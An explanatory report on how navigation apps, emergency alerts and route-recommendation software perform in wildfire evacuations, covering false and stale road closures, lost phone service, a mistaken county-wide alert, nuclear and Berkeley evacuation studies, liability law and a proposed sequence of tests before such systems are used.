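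No documented case from the hurricanes and floods of 2024 to 2026 seems comparable to the Skirball Fire. Hurricanes give agencies more time to enter closures, and during Hurricane Irma in 2017 Google Maps was already marking closed roads and using Waze reports. But a driver who follows an app to a flooded underpass and turns around is unlikely to make the news, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the apps did well.

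### False closures and reports that never expire

An app can also keep drivers off a road that is open, as Google Maps did with Scotland's A9 in September 2026, though no disaster was involved. deCourville (2026) reports in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that the single-lane detour past the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig soon filled with cars going both ways. Some drivers had to reverse to get out, and others sped past people's homes. Google said it had fixed the error, but users still reported traffic problems days later. In June 2025, the app also wrongly showed several German motorways as closed during a busy holiday period.

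In an evacuation, this error would remove an exit. In the town of 100 cars, falsely marking road A as closed would send everyone down road B and delay the last arrival from step 7 to step 13. If fire then cut road B at step 10, 30 cars would be stranded. People living along the detour would also suffer. Loupia reports that the Scottish jam lasted a whole weekend, and in a wildfire the residents trapped behind such a jam might be the ones who most need to leave.

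Comparing the reported closure with live traffic might have exposed the A9 error. Some drivers presumably ignored the app and stayed on the main road, and phones moving at normal speed along a road marked closed suggest that the closure is wrong. But software shouldn't reopen a road on that evidence alone. In a fire, the phones might belong to a fire crew or the last residents getting out. Phone data are also easy to fake. In February 2020, a German artist used 99 phones to make Google Maps show a false traffic jam. The mismatch should instead prompt someone to call the road authority, which could have settled the A9 question in minutes.

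An accurate report can do the same damage if it stays on the map after the obstacle is gone. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes another error in ordinary traffic, from October 2026. Drivers can report crashes and other obstacles, and the app asks other users to confirm them. Unconfirmed reports should expire, but that month they stayed for hours or days, in one case about a week, in cities such as Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis. McNeal suggests that the fault was on Google's servers, but the company had not explained it.

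Reports here already had an expiry time, the usual remedy for stale information, but it failed. A simple backup is to show each report's age on the map, so that drivers can discount a crash reported days ago.

Closures can also expire too soon. On an evacuated street, nobody is left to confirm that the road is still closed. If the closure expires after two hours and the map goes back to "open", the app may send the next driver down a burning street. An expired closure in a disaster area should change to "unknown" until an official or a sensor reports that the road is clear.

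The right expiry time depends on the hazard. Volunteers who request a Waze crisis alert must give an end date, and if they don't know it, they set it at five days and adjust it later. Five days is reasonable for a general smoke warning but would be much too long for a road closure, since a road can reopen during the fire, as the southbound roads out of Lahaina did.

### Lost phone service

Some residents received no alerts during the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles. Los Angeles County (2025) published a summary of an independent review by the consultancy McChrystal Group, which lists possible reasons. Coverage in the mountains was already poor, power companies had shut off the electricity that phone masts need, power lines had fallen, and heavy smoke may have weakened the signal. The review says only that these "may have been" the causes, and it doesn't show how many people each one affected.

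Poor connections also kept firefighters and police from sharing what they saw. If an officer can't report a road closure, it never reaches the app, so every map can be wrong, even on phones that still work. The review recommends giving responders reliable satellite links.

Drivers who lose their connection can fall back on a map stored on the phone. Apple Maps, for example, lets users download an area and get turn-by-turn directions offline. A stored map shows the roads but not the day's closures, so on the morning of the Skirball Fire it would have sent people onto the 405. It would be safer if it also included the official evacuation zones and routes and showed the date of its last update. Losing the signal early did the most harm in Zhao and Wong's Berkeley simulation, so the app would need to store all this before the fire season.

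Phones could also pass warnings to each other. An iPhone that receives an earthquake alert can broadcast it to nearby Apple devices, according to Apple's *Government, Emergency and Enhanced Safety Alerts on iPhone*. Apple doesn't mention doing this for fires or road closures. When no phone works, police can drive through with loudspeakers, as they did in Pacific Palisades, but this takes officers away from the junctions.

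### The alert that went to a whole county

On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning to phones across the county, which has about 10 million residents. The warning was meant only for people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge, and a correction followed about 20 minutes later. The county had told recipients that the warning applied to their area but hadn't named the fire, so most of them had no quick way to recognise the mistake. The Palisades and Eaton fires had begun two days earlier, which made the warning believable.

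If even 1% of households had left, tens of thousands of cars could have joined the roads that actual evacuees were using. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale. In the longer term, people may ignore the next alert or turn off the types of alert that phones allow them to.

The county blamed a technical fault. If so, having a colleague check the map on the operator's screen might not have helped, because the error could have occurred after the operator chose the right area. The software that passes alerts to the phone networks would have to check the message itself. It could hold any alert whose target area is missing, or many times larger than the evacuation zone it names, until a person confirms it, which would take seconds.

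The county's summary of the McChrystal review leaves out the mistaken alert. It does mention a gap in the changeover from the CodeRED alert system to Genasys ALERT, but says the gap did not appear to cause significant problems during the fires.

Newer phones can help people check whether an alert applies to them. Android alerts can now show the affected area and the user's own position on a map, according to Android Authority's *Google just made wireless emergency alerts way more useful on Android* (2026). Christoffel's *iOS 26.2 expanded one of iPhone's most important safety features* describes a similar map in Apple's new alerts. Someone 50 km from the fire could then see that the warning was for other people, if the alert carried the right area. An alert sent with the wrong area would show the whole county in the warning zone. That might make people suspicious, but they would still need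 another source to find out whether they should leave.

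## What must a system show before it is used, and who answers for it?

Operators of US nuclear plants must calculate how long it would take to evacuate the surrounding area, and local governments in California must assess their evacuation routes. Neither rule requires anyone to show that route advice works before giving it to the public. No comparable rule covers navigation apps and chatbots, which many people would open in an emergency.

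### Evacuation time estimates for nuclear plants

An evacuation time estimate is the calculated time needed to clear the emergency planning zone around a nuclear plant, typically the area within about 16 km of a large reactor. US federal regulations require one for every plant. *Criteria for Development of Evacuation Time Estimate Studies*, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how to produce one, though operators may use another method if they can justify it.

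The guidance recommends ten scenarios, with at least six expected. They cover summer and winter, weekdays and weekends, day and evening, and bad weather. In one scenario, a section of one of the busiest roads is closed, and in another, the area is full of visitors to its largest event. The guidance also suggests values for inputs that planners would otherwise have to guess.

| Input | Suggested value |
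|---|---|
| People per car, for residents | 1 to 3 |
| Share of residents without a car who get a lift | Up to 50% |
| Share of seats filled on public evacuation buses | 50%, to leave room for luggage and pets |
| Share of people just outside the zone who leave anyway | 20% |
| Road capacity in rain or light snow | 90% of normal |
| Road capacity in heavy snow | 75% of normal |

Each study reports the time to evacuate 90% of people and the time to evacuate everyone. The NRC advises officials to base decisions on the 90% figure, because the last 10% take much longer to leave. It also warns operators against combining worst-case assumptions, because an estimate that is too long could lead officials to keep people indoors when there was time to leave.

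In *Enhancing Guidance for Evacuation Time Estimate Studies*, Jones, Parr and Smith note that every nuclear plant must submit a new study after each ten-year census. Between censuses, an operator must update the estimate if population growth changes it by 25% or 30 minutes, whichever is less. The threshold is therefore 30 minutes for a four-hour estimate and 15 minutes for a one-hour estimate. The NRC also recommends an update after an event such as a bridge collapse.

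Mill Valley's 3.5-hour figure covers one of at least six scenarios that a nuclear evacuation study would include. Others would be a weekday afternoon, bad weather and a closed road.

The nuclear rules have gaps too. They set no maximum evacuation time, so an operator with a ten-hour estimate complies as fully as one with a two-hour estimate. The estimate starts when officials tell the public to leave, and the guidance assumes that officials do this promptly. In the Camp Fire, most of the available time passed before they did. Under the guidance, operators should use only traffic models with a record in such studies or in assessing transport networks, but the models need not have correctly predicted a real evacuation.

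These rules may change. On 1 July, NRC (2026) proposed opening performance-based emergency planning to all types of reactor and letting the size of the planning zone depend on the plant's design. One stated aim of the proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is to remove prescriptive language "of lesser safety significance". If a plant's zone shrank, its time estimate would presumably cover fewer people.

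### What California's laws found in Berkeley

Two California laws apply to ordinary towns, but neither sets a clearance time that a town must meet. Senate Bill 99 requires cities to identify residential developments in hazard areas that lack at least two evacuation routes. Assembly Bill 747, from 2019, requires local governments to identify their evacuation routes and assess each one's capacity, safety and viability in a range of emergencies.

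Berkeley has about 120,000 people and lies between San Francisco Bay and steep, fire-prone hills. City of Berkeley (2025) lists 139 neighbourhoods, with 1,547 residential parcels in total, that have only one way in and out. The city went further than the law requires and also looked for places where the map shows several roads but only one is a viable exit, because the others are too narrow or have hairpin turns. It found another 195 neighbourhoods, with 3,715 parcels. The legally required count alone would have missed about 70% of the parcels with one usable exit.

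Some neighbourhoods have only one exit because bollards or traffic islands block the other streets. Opening those streets in an emergency would cost far less than building a road.

For the other law, KLD Engineering's *Evacuation Route Safety, Capacity, and Viability Analysis* (2024) scored every street in the city.

| Quality | What raised or lowered a street's score | What the score leaves out |
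|---|---|---|
| Safety | Crashes, dead ends, narrow or winding stretches, road surface | Fire, flood, landslide, earthquake and tsunami risk |
| Capacity | Number of lanes and speed, for example 1,900 cars an hour per lane on multilane roads | Delays at junctions |
| Viability | Links to exits from the city, number of connecting streets, distance to fuel or charging, expected traffic | Tourists' cars, public transport, and queues that spread from one street to the next |

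KLD Engineering mapped the hazards separately from the overall safety score because residents may have to use an exposed road anyway. This is reasonable, but it means a wide, well-surfaced street can score well even if it runs beside the hillside most likely to burn. Software that imported the overall score would also need the hazard maps.

Leaving out the junctions turned out to be more serious. The city's later simulation showed that junctions, not street width, limit how fast people can leave the hills. KLD Engineering acknowledged that a traffic simulation was the best way to judge congestion, and one was already under way.

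### What Berkeley's simulation added

*Evacuation Time Study* (Buddenhagen, 2025), a memo from the city manager, summarises that simulation. Consultants modelled 14 areas at different seasons and times of day, and surveyed 1,453 people about how they would leave. If the 1923 fire, the city's worst, happened again, clearing the area would take between 1 hour 35 minutes and 4 hours 35 minutes. The city's public web text gives the longest time as 4 hours 10 minutes, and neither document explains the difference.

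A household that leaves half an hour after the evacuation order takes 40 minutes to reach safety. One that leaves after an hour takes 75 minutes, and one that leaves after an hour and a half takes 100.

In these results, evacuation was also faster when cars used every available street than when they all headed for a few designated routes, so Berkeley now treats all its roads as potential evacuation routes and tells residents to know at least two ways out. Sending people out in phases didn't shorten the evacuation, and sometimes lengthened it. Phasing had worked better in simulations of Marin County, across the bay, so the vendor of a route recommender can't assume that a rule that works in one town will work in another.

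Berkeley then compared its evacuation time with the speed of the fire, a step that neither state law specifies. City staff estimated that a repeat of the 1923 fire would take about five hours to spread from the city's eastern edge to Shattuck Avenue, near the centre. They assumed the evacuation order would go out an hour before the fire reached the city, but the simulated fire still caught some people on the road. The city doesn't estimate how many, and it warns residents not to choose their routes using the model, which represents only one possible fire.

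The Berkeley model assumes an hour of warning, which may be optimistic. In Pacific Palisades, the first evacuation order came 40 minutes after homes began burning. With the same delay, Berkeley's evacuation would start an hour and 40 minutes later than in the model.

The survey answers are probably optimistic too. Only 1% of respondents said they would ignore an order, whereas phone data suggest that fewer than half of people complied in the Kincade Fire. The city owns two shuttles but would need 262 buses, 48 wheelchair vans and 66 ambulances for the 1923 scenario. In the memo, Buddenhagen does not mention checking the traffic model against a real evacuation.

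Berkeley restricted extra homes in the hills partly because of evacuation. In 2022, California's housing department found that the city hadn't shown that the homes would affect safety, and that the analysis it cited was too general. The new study was partly a response, and estimated that building every extra home allowed by state law would roughly double evacuation times in the 1923 scenario. The state asked for better evidence because the city wanted to restrict building, so a city that only wanted to recommend a route would not face the same challenge.

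### Navigation apps, chatbots and the courts

An app company doesn't have to estimate clearance times, test a set of scenarios or tell a city how its software would route people out. Its relationship with the driver rests mostly on its terms of service. In its terms for Maps, Google tells users that actual conditions may differ from the map, that they should use their own judgement, and that they use the service at their own risk.

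No court seems to have ruled on directions that an app gave during a disaster. The nearest cases involve ordinary trips:

- In 2011, a Utah court dismissed a claim by Lauren Rosenberg, whom a car had hit as she followed Google's walking directions along a highway. It found that Google owed her no legal duty.
- In 2023, the family of Philip Paxson sued Google after he died driving off a collapsed bridge in North Carolina. They alleged that residents had told the company about the bridge years earlier.
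- In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

The Paxson claim would matter most in a fire, because it depends on what the company knew. A company that was notified of a road closure and failed to show it is in a weaker position than one that was never told. The Air Canada decision doesn't bind American courts, but its reasoning would apply to an agency like Cal Fire that puts a chatbot on its own website.

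Suing the agency is harder. California's Emergency Services Act protects state and local governments from claims over discretionary decisions in an emergency, and recommending one road over another would probably count as such a decision.

European law is moving towards holding the vendor liable. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. It also counts a connected digital service as part of the product if the product needs it to work, and gives traffic data for a navigation system as an example. Courts will have to decide whether a bad route in a wildfire is a "defect".

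### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to test such systems. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, or if it dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. Software that reverses lanes or controls signals during an evacuation would probably fall under the road-traffic rule, and software that sends ambulances to collect patients would probably fall under the dispatch rule. A navigation app probably falls under neither, because it advises drivers but doesn't control traffic.

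Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep automatic logs and let a person overrule or stop the system. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The Act may also exclude conventional software, since it isn't meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people. An exit sign that uses machine learning and one that follows such rules could both send someone into a smoky corridor but be subject to different laws.

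### Who answers for a wrong route

Around nuclear plants, responsibilities are fairly clear. The operator calculates evacuation times and recommends what to do, and state and local authorities decide. Those authorities must also agree to the traffic control plans in the evacuation time study.

In January 2025, Los Angeles County's policies conflicted over who had authority to decide on evacuations and carry them out, according to the county's account of an independent review. The protocols for sending alerts were the only exception. The review recommended changing the policies and the County Code so that firefighters, police and emergency managers know who decides on warnings and orders. It also recommended structured police training in evacuations and traffic control. Better software wouldn't have solved the conflict over authority, because a vendor has nobody to send a recommended route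 to if two agencies each expect the other to give the order.

When a route goes wrong, the person who could most easily have prevented it depends on the fault.

| Fault | Who could best have prevented it | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The order came late | The official with authority to issue it | Times of the fire reports, the advice and the order |
| A closure never reached the app | The agency that closed the road | When the agency sent the closure, and to whom |
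| The app received a closure but didn't show it | The app company | Times of receipt and display |
| The software sent too many cars down one road | The vendor, and the official who approved the plan | Inputs, software version and advice given |
| The driver ignored a clear and correct instruction | The driver | What the driver's screen showed |

Officials and app companies were both partly at fault in the Skirball Fire. The apps' terms of service put most of the responsibility on the driver, who usually knows least about the road ahead. It seems fair to hold drivers responsible for what they can see, such as flames or a police barrier, but not for a closure two kilometres away.

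None of this can be settled without records, and the police kept few on the first night of the Palisades Fire.

### A sequence of evidence before use

No agency seems to require a full series of tests for route advice. The methods and failures described so far suggest a series in which each step exposes more people to the system's mistakes than the one before.

A developer would start by testing the system on replays of past evacuations, which puts nobody at risk. The system should never recommend a road after receiving a report that it is closed. The developer should also publish how often the system recommended a road that fire or water cut off before the drivers got through.

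Next, the system would run silently during real emergencies, storing its advice while officials made their own decisions without seeing it. Unlike a replay, this tests whether the data feeds work under live conditions. A single town would wait too long for enough emergencies, so this test suits a national agency better. Canada averaged about 51 wildfire evacuations a year between 2008 and 2018. If a system got through 50 evacuations without recommending an unsafe road, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, so one good year would be encouraging but not conclusive.

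Drills would then test what the software can't compute, such as whether residents understand the message and how long crews take to set up a contraflow lane. Mill Valley has already had volunteers drive part of its evacuation plan.

The last step would be limited use, in which the system might at first advise only officials, or only one zone at the start of a hurricane evacuation. It would log every recommendation with the data behind it and the name of the person who approved it.

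Operators also need a way to withdraw advice. Los Angeles County took about 20 minutes to correct its mistaken alert in January 2025. In that time, 300 cars would take the wrong road from a lane that carries 900 an hour. A correction may never reach a phone without a signal, so each recommendation should have an expiry time, after which the phone shows a stored official route.

Some organisations have taken individual steps. Nuclear operators estimate evacuation times for many scenarios, Berkeley has compared its estimate with what happened in a fire, and Google has tested altered routing in ordinary traffic. Waze avoids some evacuation zones by default, which is a form of limited use. No agency seems to have published a replay test or a silent run of a route recommender.

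### When waiting costs lives

Critics of such a sequence can argue that more fires will happen before it is finished. People in Paradise and Lahaina died with no route recommender directing traffic, and even a mediocre one might have helped. Blocking a useful tool also causes deaths, but nobody traces them back to the regulator.

The argument is sound if the system is right often enough. Suppose a typical fire exposes 100 people on the roads when nobody guides them, and a system halves this number when its advice is good and doubles it when its advice is bad. If the advice is bad in one fire out of ten, the average number of people exposed falls to 65, and holding the system back through two fires exposes 70 more people than using it would. If the advice is bad in more than one fire out of three, the system does more harm than good.

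Nobody can tell which of these systems they have without testing it. Replaying past fires is the cheapest and quickest test. In 20 replays, a system that fails one time in ten would give bad advice about twice, and one that fails one time in three would do so nearly seven times. Requiring replays would cause little delay because nobody has to wait for a new fire.

The later steps are slower, and whether a system can skip some of them depends on the kind of advice it gives. A map that shows official closures and the time of each report could be released after replays and a short silent run, since at worst it usually leaves drivers no better informed than before. A system that sends thousands of people down an unfamiliar road can cause a traffic jam, so it should go through every step.

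If a system running silently predicts that fire will cut a road in 20 minutes and officials haven't noticed, its operators would need to warn them. The agency and the vendor should agree beforehand when an operator may contact officials, whom to call, and that the official who takes the call still decides what to do.
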